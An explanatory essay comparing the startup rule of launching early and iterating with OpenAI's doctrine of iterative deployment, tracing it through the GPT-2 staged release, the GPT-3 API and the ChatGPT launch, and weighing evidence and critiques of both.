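# Startup "ship early and iterate" culture and the origins of OpenAI's safety philosophy

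## What is the rule of launching early, and why do startups follow it?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and to make sure everyone benefits from it. Much of its safety research is on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and within accepted values. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases its systems step by step and learns from how people use them, which it believes makes later systems safer.

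The advice that partners at the startup accelerator Y Combinator (YC) repeat most often is to launch a minimal product early and then improve it based on users' reactions. YC gives young companies a little money and a few months of intensive advice in return for shares. Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist, started it with three colleagues in 2005. By 2019 it was investing $150,000 each in about 200 startups, twice a year (Y Combinator, 2019). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a founder in YC's first group of companies and later ran YC.

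OpenAI's account of how to make AI safe closely resembles a startup rule for finding customers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once led the organisation that teaches the rule. It is unclear how deep the resemblance goes, since two doctrines can share a vocabulary but differ in what they require. Even where they match, the match need not come from Altman's background, because AI developers with quite different careers might have reached the same view for their own reasons. The most important question is whether the method works for AI at all. Startups use it to correct their mistakes, but some mistakes with powerful AI might leave nobody able to correct them. The answers depend largely on what the startup rule is, why it works where it does, and what it assumes.

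### The rule in its own texts

Graham (2006) gave the classic statement of the rule in *The Hardest Lessons for Startups to Learn*, a talk to would-be founders. The first of its seven lessons, "Release Early," is to "get a version 1 out fast, then improve it based on users' reactions." Graham thought a first version should do little, but what it does should work, because users put up with a product that has few features and hate a buggy one. His second lesson was to keep improving the product every day or two, and he thought releasing early would be bad advice without it. Altman is one of five people Graham thanks for reading drafts.

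Three years later, *Startups in 13 Sentences* (Graham, 2009) gave a somewhat different reason for launching early. Graham argued that founders have not really started work until they launch, and that this matters more than beating rivals to market. Launching teaches them what they should have been building, and until they know that, they are wasting their time. He therefore saw the main value of the first product as a pretext for engaging users. He would keep "Understand your users" if he could keep only one of his 13 sentences, and he treated launching early as a means to that understanding.

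YC's partners have since made this standard advice. Geoff Ralston, who later became YC's president, begins *YC's Essential Startup Advice* (2017) by telling founders to launch right away, which he considers the only way to fully understand customers' problems and whether the product solves them. He would rather launch a mediocre product now than a perfect one later, as long as it has a "quantum of utility", meaning enough value to some customers to outweigh its flaws.

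In *The Art of Shipping Early and Often*, founder David Mack (2016) recalls that his company, the design service SketchDeck, spent months on a product that had no users. After joining YC, he and his colleagues released a series of small products, spending less time on each: three months, then a week, then a day, then a few hours. The most popular was a single web page that sent a file and an email address to the founders' inbox. Mack later applied the same approach to individual features. Some were so basic that everyone complained as soon as they appeared, which pleased him because the complaints proved that customers wanted the feature and that the team had wasted no effort finding out. The drawbacks he mentions are a less polished product and some minor early damage to the company's reputation.

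### Where it came from

The rule is older than YC. Graham wrote that he had been repeating it since 1993 as the right way to write any software. Open-source programmers, who publish their code for anyone to use and change, had a slogan for it, "release early, release often", which Eric Raymond made famous in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. Raymond argued that if enough people run and read a program, someone will soon hit each bug and someone else will see how to fix it. He had in mind users who were largely programmers and could fix the bugs they found.

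The entrepreneur Eric Ries gave the startup version of this rule its best-known term, the minimum viable product (MVP). In *The Lean Startup* (2011), he advised founders to build an MVP, the version of a product that lets them learn the most about customers with the least effort. The faults he wanted them to find were more often in the business plan than in the code.

The most quoted form of the rule comes from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI: founders who are not embarrassed by the first version of their product have launched too late. The programmer Willison (2009) quoted an early wording on his blog. In *If There Aren't Any Typos In This Essay, We Launched Too Late!*, Hoffman (2017) explains the rule partly through history. When he started out, products needed raw materials and distribution was expensive, so people in business learned to be prudent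 and precise. Because software removed much of that expense, businesses had much less commercial reason to be cautious.

Facebook's version was "Move fast and break things". In a 2012 letter to investors, part of which CBS News reprinted, Mark Zuckerberg argued that most companies slow down as they grow because they fear mistakes more than losing opportunities. He wrote that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. Facebook later changed the motto to "Move fast with stable infrastructure". Hoffman introduced the story on his podcast, in Masters of Scale's *Episode Transcript* (2018), by speaking of a chief executive's responsibility not to break things on such a scale, but Zuckerberg explained the change in terms of time. Engineers had begun to lose more time going back to fix bugs than they gained by hurrying, so the company spent heavily on tools for testing and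 shipping code.

### Why it should work

Startups launch early because founders do not know what users want and cannot work it out by thinking harder. Graham's example was Reddit, an early YC company that did not know who its almost half a million monthly visitors were. He also believed that nearly every initial plan is broken. If Microsoft and Apple had stuck to theirs, Microsoft would be selling programming languages and Apple would be selling printed circuit boards.

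Asking people in advance helps less than one might expect, because they predict their own reactions badly. Hoffman gives the example of Facebook's photo tagging. Most people would refuse a product that let others upload pictures of them and label them for all their friends to see, yet he says users were happy with it once Facebook offered it. If that is right, founders can learn what they need only by watching people use a real product. Launching lets them do this, but they have to build a version first, and its flaws may do harm.

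The first version should be small because everything a team builds before it has users rests on guesses, and a larger version contains more of them. Wufoo, a YC company that made online forms, released its form-builder before the database meant to sit behind it. About 83,000 people tried it. Linux users complained that it relied too much on Flash, a browser add-on of the time, and the founders rewrote it. Graham argued that if they had waited to release everything at once, they would have found the problem only after building it deep into the product.

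Startups also launch early because their money is limited, so each month of polishing leaves one less month for corrections. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a team has funds for twelve months, and a careful product takes six months to build and has a one in five chance of being what customers want. The team can make two attempts, which give it a 36% chance of success. If it instead builds a crude version every month, and the crudeness halves each attempt's chance to one in ten, twelve attempts give it a 72% chance, twice as high even though each release is worse. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failed release does no harm beyond the lost month.

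Graham had psychological reasons too. People work harder after a launch because a problem that was intriguing in an unreleased product becomes alarming once users have it. The strain of finishing the first version also shows whether the founders can stand each other, which is better to know early.

Graham argued from his own experience that many startups had died because they were slow to release and none because they were too quick. YC was about a year old when he wrote this, so the sample was small. In another essay, which Mack quotes, Graham described late launching as the visible sign of several distinct weaknesses, including a failure to understand the problem and a fear of dealing with users. Startups with those weaknesses might well have died even if they had launched early.

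### Does it work?

The main studies each test one part of the reasoning for launching early. None of them runs the direct test, which would be to make some startups launch early and others wait.

The largest study concerns experiments on live users. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page or feature to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how the groups behave. In *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019) followed 35,918 technology startups for 173 weeks, from April 2015 to July 2018, recording when each one installed A/B testing software and how many page views its website drew. Only about 17% ever used such software.

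Companies that ran tests had 280% more page views than those that did not, but most of that gap reflects other differences between the two groups. When the researchers compared each firm with itself before and after adoption, the difference fell to 46%. It fell to just under 12% when they also allowed for other web tools that firms were adopting at the same time, and to 8.5% when they allowed for each firm's existing growth trend. Koning and colleagues put the effect at roughly 10%. *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, the version later published in a journal, reports an improvement of 30% to 100% after a year of use. The study is observational, and although the direction of the effect looks fairly solid, its size does not.

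In the 2019 paper, firms that adopted testing also launched between 9% and 18% more products and had more extreme outcomes, with more weeks of very high traffic and more weeks of none. Testing mainly benefited companies more than about five years old. The youngest firms seemed, if anything, to get fewer page views with testing, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. They were also more likely to end up with no visitors. The researchers interpret this as "failing fast," in which young firms learn that an idea is bad and drop it. Dropping a bad idea helps a founder who can move on to something else.

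Randomised trials give firmer evidence on a narrower point. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* reports the first, which Arnaldo Camuffo of Bocconi University and his colleagues ran with 116 Italian startups. Every startup received ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market. The researchers also taught a random half to work like scientists, which meant stating a theory of why the business should succeed, deriving hypotheses from it, and testing them. In a column for VoxEU, they reported that the 59 startups with the extra training changed direction 26 times over the year, compared with 12 times in the control group, and that 24 of them dropped out, compared with 20 in the control group.

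*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) then pooled this trial with three more in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms. The scientific training made founders 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their project, and brought that decision forward by about 2.7 weeks on average. It also made them more likely to change direction exactly once and less likely to do so more than twice. Their firms earned about €7,000 more in revenue than the control firms over the period, but this is the least reliable of the results because many firms had no revenue and one had almost €1.5 million.

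These trials suggest that feedback is not enough by itself. They do not show that feedback beats planning, because both groups learned to run interviews, surveys and A/B tests. One London founder who sold consumer electronics had a theory that his customers cared about solving a problem, not about specifications. He tested it by advertising memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than the cards he advertised as products. Without the theory, he would have had no particular reason to try that change before any other.

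The case for launching early may not extend to scaling early. *When do startups scale?* (Lee and Kim, 2024) distinguishes launching a product from scaling a company, which means committing money and people to a settled idea and expanding the customer base. Lee and Kim dated the start of scaling by when a startup first advertised for managers and sales staff. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, they used 6.3 million job postings from more than 38,000 American startups, and those that scaled within six to twelve months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail. They found no sign that early scalers made up for this with more successful sales or stock market listings. They argue that scaling cuts learning short, and the early scalers did run far fewer A/B tests. This is a correlation, and weak companies may scale early for other reasons. But it agrees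 with YC's own teaching, since Ralston also tells founders not to scale until they have built something people want. Saerom Lee followed his investors' advice to move fast and break things when he was a student founder, and he blames it for his company's collapse.

### What the rule relies on

In the invented example, the team lost one month on each failed release. Real web startups come close to this because they usually meet five conditions.

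Startups notice failure quickly. If nobody wants a product, founders can see it in the traffic figures, and Mack suggests that three months without clear growth in users is warning enough. But they quickly notice only the failures that somebody is measuring. Graham told founders to put a chart of user numbers on the wall because whatever they measure tends to improve, and added that they should therefore be careful what they measure.

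Startups can also trace a failure to its cause. Wufoo's users said Flash was the problem. When users can't explain what is wrong, an A/B test can isolate the effect of a single change. The Camuffo trials suggest that finding the cause takes more work than the slogans imply, because a founder with plenty of feedback but no hypothesis can keep changing direction.

When an early launch fails, it affects few people. Ralston recommends finding 10 to 100 customers who love the product, so a bad first version disappoints perhaps a few dozen people. Larger companies get similar protection from A/B tests, which show unfinished work to only a fraction of their users.

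Perhaps most important, the company can undo the damage. Zuckerberg limited his case for speed to internet software "that you can change every day". In *Meet Reid*, a page for people who work with him, Hoffman writes that he prefers quick, imperfect work to slow perfection "as long as we can recover" from the mistakes. Suppose instead that one failed release in twenty ruins the company outright. The team with twelve quick attempts still has a better chance of success than the team with two slow ones, 58% against 35%, but its chance of ruin is now 26%, against 7%. Whether the quick method is still the right choice depends on how bad ruin would be and whom it would affect.

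The last condition is that the people affected by a crude product have chosen to use it and can leave. Startups cannot force anyone to use their software, as Graham pointed out, and the typical visitor is ready to click the Back button. Someone who dislikes the product loses only a few minutes. This condition did not always hold, even in Facebook's early history. Before Facebook, Zuckerberg built Facemash, a prank site on which Harvard students rated each other's looks, and the students in the pictures had not asked to be there. He now calls it mean-spirited and says he would not do it again. Photo tagging raises a milder form of the same problem, since the person in the picture may not have chosen to post it.

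### The exceptions advisers allow

Startup advisers acknowledge exceptions to the rule. Graham conceded in a footnote that a startup can die from releasing something full of bugs and not fixing them fast enough. Hoffman has distinguished embarrassment from indictment, and in remarks quoted by WinBuzzer, he said that a launch came too soon if it brings lawsuits, alienates users or wastes money. On his podcast, he drew a line "between fixable and fatal" and noted that physical products are much more expensive to change than software.

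YC's exceptions are more systematic. The slides in Y Combinator's *How to Plan an MVP* recommend a lean product, built in weeks, for most companies. They reserve a "heavy MVP" for companies in closely regulated businesses such as insurance and banking, and for those in biotech, "hard tech" or very ambitious projects. In a 2019 lecture that YC published, partner Jared Friedman defined a hard-tech company as one that needs a lot of time and money to build its first product and may find, even then, that nobody can build it. The product does not have to be physical. A company trying to build AGI would fit both parts of the definition.

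Friedman thinks most of YC's advice still applies to such companies, but he replaces the quick launch with a series of steps. Each step is as small as possible and has a milestone that persuades investors to fund the next. Boom, which is developing a supersonic passenger jet, began with computer simulations and a plastic model that its founders took to airlines. Solugen, a chemicals company, started with a beaker that made about a cup of hydrogen peroxide and worked up to a full plant. Another YC company built a test satellite in under three months for less than $50,000, when a useful one would have cost at least $10 million.

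Nearly all of these exceptions protect the company. Graham was worried about startups dying, Hoffman about lawsuits and wasted capital, and Friedman about running out of money before there is anything to sell. Harm to other people comes up mostly through legal requirements, such as Friedman's warning that founders may not sell a medical product before American regulators approve it. Where the law left room, a founder could win praise on Hoffman's podcast for going ahead. Kara Goldin, who started the drinks company Hint, sold bottled drinks without preservatives while she was still looking for a way to extend their shelf life. The drinks lasted only a few weeks and could grow mould, so she monitored them constantly.

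## What does OpenAI mean by iterative deployment, and how far does it match the startup rule?

Startup advisers recommend early launches mainly for the good of the company. OpenAI recommends them for the sake of safety. The fullest statement of its case is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from March 2025. Put in order, the argument has four steps:

1. AI improves gradually. AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and no single moment will turn toy systems into world-changing ones.
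2. The way to make the next system safe is therefore to learn from the current one.
3. Theory and laboratory work cannot teach developers everything they need to know, because they cannot predict every problem a system will cause.
4. Developers should therefore release the current system, with safeguards, and study how people use it. If progress is continuous, OpenAI concludes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

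The argument depends mostly on its first step, the continuity premise, which holds that AI improves in small enough steps for lessons from one system to apply to the next. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump to AGI. If that were right, developers would learn little about the strong system from weak ones, and they could only practice for it by treating weak systems more cautiously than seemed necessary. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It also thinks disagreement over whether progress is sudden or gradual explains why some people in the field saw the launch of ChatGPT as a setback for safety and others saw it as a chance to learn.

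OpenAI's evidence for continuity is that models have grown steadily more useful. This doesn't quite support the argument, because usefulness could grow steadily even if a safeguard that worked on one model failed on the next. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for present systems but expects sudden changes of this kind. OpenAI partly concedes the point, calling lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, "useful but not definitive" for future ones. With that concession, the argument still supports release as a good source of evidence about the next system, but the evidence cannot establish that the next system is safe.

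The fourth step also doesn't fully follow from the third. Developers may need to watch real people use a system, but a few hundred testers might reveal many of the same problems as a hundred million customers. Besides learning about safety and misuse, OpenAI says it wants to give society time to adapt and to bring people the benefits of AI. These two aims help support the fourth step, because a small trial does little for either.

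Releasing AI systems early may not give society more time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a blogger's analysis of an earlier OpenAI text, discusses the worry that releases shorten the time left before powerful AI arrives. Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a starting gun that greatly increased interest and spending. Faster development can cancel out the time gained by seeing the technology earlier. Suppose that if developers worked in private, the public would first see the technology after six years and a very powerful system would arrive after ten, leaving four years to prepare. If a developer instead releases an early version after one year, and the resulting rush brings the powerful system forward to year five, the public still has only four years. OpenAI's answer, as Astral Codex Ten reconstructs it, is that people would use the time better because they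 would have concrete systems to think about.

### When OpenAI would hold back

OpenAI does not promise to release everything. It expects that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits. It says it might test such models in secure settings, deploy them in constrained environments, limit them to trusted users, or keep them internal and release only tools or technologies they have developed. For example, OpenAI might withhold a model that could design dangerous viruses but share a vaccine the model had designed.

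These options give up much of what release is supposed to achieve. Trusted users can still find faults, but the wider public gets no experience with the system. If OpenAI released only a vaccine, it would learn almost nothing about how people might misuse the model used to develop it. The restrictions are sensible, but they would leave OpenAI with less real-world evidence about its most dangerous systems than about its others.

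In the same post OpenAI sorts the possible failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and disruption of society. It says each carries risks that range from harm to one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving." Nobody could correct a failure at that extreme or learn from it afterwards. Smaller failures might give warning of a larger one, but only if the continuity premise holds for that kind of failure. Otherwise OpenAI has to rely on its other principles. It promises to act before risks fully materialise, to study dangerous behaviour in secure environments, and to layer its safeguards so that an accident would require all of them to fail.

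### How the wording developed

OpenAI practised iterative deployment before it settled on the name. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes an approach that "emphasizes continuous iteration." The company had sold access to its language model GPT-3 since June 2020 through an API, an interface that lets other developers build products on a model. It analysed risks before release, started with a private trial, ran pilots of new uses with a few customers, and reviewed incidents afterwards. OpenAI used this staged release, with a check between steps, to learn as much as possible at small scale before launching more widely.

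The 2022 post also has OpenAI's most concrete evidence that developers learn things from users that they would not have guessed. OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malicious software. It then stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 in a much wider range of ways, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of its models' output because it feared long fake articles. A pilot then showed that the caps had little effect on rule violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger.

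This is decent support for the third step of the argument, although OpenAI was reporting on itself and gave few figures. The case was also favourable, because OpenAI could see how customers were using the model, change its rules, and cut off anyone who broke them. In a footnote, the company said it was not suggesting that everyone should take the same approach, or that the approach would suit every possible AI system.

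OpenAI was using the current name, "iterative deployment", by November 2022, when it announced ChatGPT. The phrase headed a passage in the announcement that presented the chatbot as the latest step in a series of increasingly safe and useful systems (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI asked users to report harmful answers, especially ones that might come up in ordinary use, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

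Early the next year, OpenAI extended the idea from language models to AGI. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that the company should release weaker systems first and keep learning from them, so that developers would face as few scenarios as possible with only "one shot to get it right". It did not claim that earlier releases would eliminate such scenarios. OpenAI also called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", and hoped that people could work out what they wanted from AI while the stakes were still fairly low.

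In the same text, OpenAI already described the first AGI as a point on a continuum, but added that AGI might speed up its own progress. It expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if the beginning was slow. In that case there might be few releases, or none, between a system that is safe to learn from and one that is not. OpenAI thought a slower transition would be easier to make safe, and that AGI developers might have to agree to slow down at critical points. In its 2025 post, OpenAI doesn't repeat the warning about the final stages, though it admits it could be wrong about how progress will unfold.

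OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) is closer to ordinary product policy. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it released new systems gradually to a growing number of people. It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and said that future systems might need longer. It also wanted governments involved so that no developer would cut corners to get ahead.

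Altman (2026) gives the most recent account of the doctrine's origin in *Our principles*, published that April. He wrote that OpenAI's nervousness about GPT-2 was misplaced but led it to discover iterative deployment, which he called one of the most important things the company had figured out. He put the doctrine under the heading of resilience, arguing that society needs time to contend with each new level of AI capability. He added that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, since the company also had to make the systems themselves safe.

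Learning from use has been part of iterative deployment since 2022. OpenAI's later additions mostly concern society as a whole, so the oldest version is closest to the startup rule.

### Altman's argument about power

A few days after publishing those principles, Altman gave a different justification at a conference held by the payments company Stripe. In Stripe's *A conversation with Sam Altman*, the company's chief executive, Patrick Collison, asked how Altman hoped his involvement had changed the course of AI. Altman replied that iterative deployment was the most controversial decision in OpenAI's history, and recalled that many people thought releasing ChatGPT was "insanely dangerous". He said the rough consensus among people working on AI was that a small group who understood safety should keep the technology locked up and share its benefits with the world. He objected because this would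 concentrate power, and because he thought most people do good things with new tools.

This is Altman's own account of his opponents, given more than three years after the event. It leaves out their strongest reason for caution, that release itself might cause or hasten a disaster. But OpenAI had raised the worry about power before. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already listed "decentralized power" among the benefits of wide access. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* cites history to support the claim that concentrated power makes societies fragile.

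The argument about power does not depend on the continuity premise, because wide access might stop a few people from controlling AI even if OpenAI learned nothing from its users. But this argument conflicts with the safety argument over the most powerful systems. Concentrated control is most worrying with those systems, and OpenAI says it might restrict them to trusted users. Its option of releasing only what an AI has developed, and not the AI itself, looks very much like the plan Altman objected to. He allows for this conflict in his principles, where he imagines periods when OpenAI would give up some of people's freedom to use AI in exchange for more resilience.

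TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him in November 2026 describing one disaster in which people permanently lose control to AI, and another in which a person, company or country becomes far too powerful. Wide release may reduce the danger of concentrated power but increase the danger of losing control, and nobody has a common scale for comparing them.

It is also unclear how widely OpenAI's way of releasing models distributes power. ChatGPT users gain a tool, but OpenAI keeps the model and can change or withdraw it. In 2023 the company described this as a safety advantage, because offering models through its own services lets it monitor and act on misuse. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run and alter it, would give outsiders more power, but OpenAI could not take the copies back. The control that lets OpenAI correct its mistakes therefore also limits how much power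 its releases give to others. Altman accepts that access is not enough, and writes that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about AI.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in wide access, because that is what it sells. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* treats the principles as also justifying the company's business decisions. The argument could still be right, but the commercial interest is a reason to ask what OpenAI would do if spreading power conflicted with selling its products.

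### The two doctrines compared

OpenAI's doctrine matches the launch-early rule closely on how to learn, and much less closely on what can go wrong.

| Feature | Launch-early rule | Iterative deployment | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a launch | Find out what users want before the money runs out | Find out how systems fail and how people misuse them; let society adapt; spread benefits | Partial |
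| Source of feedback | Users' complaints, traffic figures, A/B tests | Users' reports, monitoring of use, tests before and after release | Close |
| What counts as failure | Too few people want the product | Misuse, misaligned AI or disruption of society | Weak |
| Who bears it | Mainly founders and investors | Users, and people who never chose to use the system | Weak |
| What would stop a launch | A product that is not yet useful, a legal bar, or a threat to the company | Dangerous abilities without sufficient safeguards | Weak |
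| Society's adaptation | No counterpart | A main reason to release gradually | None |
| Dispersal of power | No counterpart | A reason to release widely | None |

The reasons for launching early are nearly the same in iterative deployment and the startup rule. Graham believed that almost every startup's first plan is broken. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan in a vacuum. Both conclude that developers should release something limited and watch how people use it. GPT-3's private trial also roughly matches Ralston's advice to begin with 10 to 100 customers.

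User feedback is less reliable for safety than for sales. Users are the best judges of whether they like a product, but people using GPT-3 to send spam had no reason to report themselves, so OpenAI had to catch them by monitoring. Users may also be content with something that harms others. OpenAI's example in 2022 was fully automated copywriting, which can help content producers but damage the supply of information for everyone else. Feedback on safety and feedback on sales sometimes agree. OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, as alignment research, and customers overwhelmingly preferred it. The company warned that it could not count on this every time.

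In these sources, Altman comes closest to the spirit of the startup rule when he recalls GPT-4. He told Collison that OpenAI's staff used the finished model for about eight months before its release, and wondered whether they had whipped each other into a frenzy, because they had "no feedback to keep us in check or sane". At the time, OpenAI presented much of that delay as necessary safety work. Both could be true, since a team can do useful safety work during a delay and still lose perspective. In the same conversation, Altman drew on what he had learned at YC about choosing co-founders, but he did not mention YC when he explained iterative deployment.

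The two differ more in how much harm a failure can do. For the invented startup with funds for twelve months, the last failed release did no more damage than the first. Each OpenAI system is meant to be more capable than the last, so a late failure could do far more harm than an early one. OpenAI recognises this, and wrote in 2023 that it was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI. The closest startup parallel is Friedman's advice for hard-tech companies, where each step is also larger than the one before. Those founders need to satisfy investors before they go on, whereas OpenAI would need to show that the next system was safe for people who had no part in the decision.

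OpenAI has a separate policy for this purpose, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under it, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Startup advisers have no comparable policy. However, Fortune (2025) quoted a line in which OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Graham, by contrast, thought learning was a better reason to launch early than beating rivals to market.

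OpenAI has since stated a stricter condition for the most powerful systems. *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". A year later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable such systems become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that developers kept to it.

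A decision about launching also doesn't cover every risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks that summer and put its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold. One reason it gave was that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. A startup's unreleased product can waste the founders' money but is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the company.

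Mowshowitz also thinks iterative deployment works only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. Startups use feedback this way. Mack treated three months without clear growth as a warning, and the training in the Camuffo trials made founders more willing to abandon their projects. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment outweighed the benefits. But it did not say, then or in the 2025 post, what it might observe among users that would lead it to stop. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds, but OpenAI describes it as a guide to testing models before release, so it doesn't specify this either.

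A founder has no particular need to give society time to adjust to a new product, and a successful startup usually tries to win as much of its market as it can. So even if Altman's years at YC explain why OpenAI wants to learn from users, its concern with society's adaptation and with concentrated power probably came from somewhere else.

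## How did OpenAI go from withholding a model to launching ChatGPT?

Some of OpenAI's concern with giving society time to adapt goes back to 2019, when it held back its GPT-2 language model. It began using the term "iterative deployment" three years later. OpenAI now says it moved from too much caution to learning by releasing models. If that account is right, the reasons it gave at the time of each release should resemble the reasons it gives now. If they differ, OpenAI probably shaped at least part of the iterative deployment doctrine to fit what it had already done.

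### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening with several coherent paragraphs. It had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a rough measure of its size. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a research paper, a version of the model less than a tenth of the size, and the code for generating text with that version.

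OpenAI said it withheld the model because it feared people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", giving fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing as examples. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could build a similar model, but thought withholding this one would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

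Some researchers considered this a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it updated its February post to introduce the term "staged release", which it defined as the gradual release of a family of models. This was meant to give people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society, and evaluate the effects after each stage. OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions privately with researchers in AI and security. It released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019), almost nine months after the announcement.

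| 2019 | Parameters in the largest public version | Growth since the last stage | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | | On familiar topics, the full model wrote reasonable samples about half the time |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times | Riskier than the small version, but much less so than the full one; many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; readers found its articles almost as credible as real ones |
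| November | 1,558 million | 2.0 times | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

OpenAI used evidence to decide on the last stage of GPT-2's release. Its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This is close to what it later called iterative deployment. The large difference is that OpenAI could have obtained these scores without releasing anything to the public, because the researchers who ran the survey had private access.

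Other findings were reasons for caution. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It had also said then that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan to release the full model. It never said how bad the findings would have to be, and it released the full model as planned.

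The lack of evidence of misuse does little to show that GPT-2 wasn't misused, because OpenAI had limited ability to detect it. People who downloaded the model could run it on their own computers, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also couldn't take back a version it had released. If a stage of the release went badly, OpenAI could only withhold the next version.

By August the chipmaker Nvidia had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model of the same type as GPT-2, and by November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

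*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an academic survey, interprets the GPT-2 release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. The survey also proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model, since auditors who depend on the developer might fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2, though they still reported some unwelcome findings.

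### GPT-3 and controlled access

In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, its first commercial product. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and got the model's continuation back, so OpenAI kept control over how the model was used, which it had lacked with GPT-2.

In testimony to the US Senate, Altman said that OpenAI had "publicly released" both the GPT-2 family in 2019 and the GPT-3 family in 2020. The two releases differed greatly in safety terms because anyone could keep a copy of GPT-2 for good, whereas API customers never received a copy of GPT-3. OpenAI could therefore correct mistakes in GPT-3 after release, which made its position much closer to that of a web startup that can change its software every day.

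Controlling access through a hosted service works only while the model's weights stay secret. Stability AI, a British company, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked them 12 days after the service opened.

The API also changed what OpenAI could learn. OpenAI had listed spam as a likely misuse in February 2019, but none of its four research partners for GPT-2 studied it. They studied disinformation, extremist propaganda, bias and the detection of machine-written text. OpenAI later caught spam, among other misuses, by monitoring GPT-3's customers. So by 2020 or soon after, OpenAI was doing what the doctrine recommends, and for one of the same reasons, though it had not yet settled on the name.

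The API also let OpenAI charge for each use. Either revenue or catching spammers might have been reason enough to choose an API, so that choice alone doesn't show which motive mattered more.

GPT-3 was also a much bigger step up in size than any of the GPT-2 releases. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the full GPT-2, while each GPT-2 version was only two or three times as large as the one before.

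### The ChatGPT launch

OpenAI already described ChatGPT as an example of iterative deployment when it launched the product at the end of November 2022, so it did not invent the doctrine later to explain ChatGPT's success. But Greg Brockman, the company's president, remembers a more practical purpose for the launch.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman explained why OpenAI launched ChatGPT before GPT-4. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4, and he was sure it would change the world. He wanted to launch ChatGPT first, using the older GPT-3.5, so that the infrastructure for serving a language model to large numbers of people would be "battle-tested" by the time GPT-4 came out.

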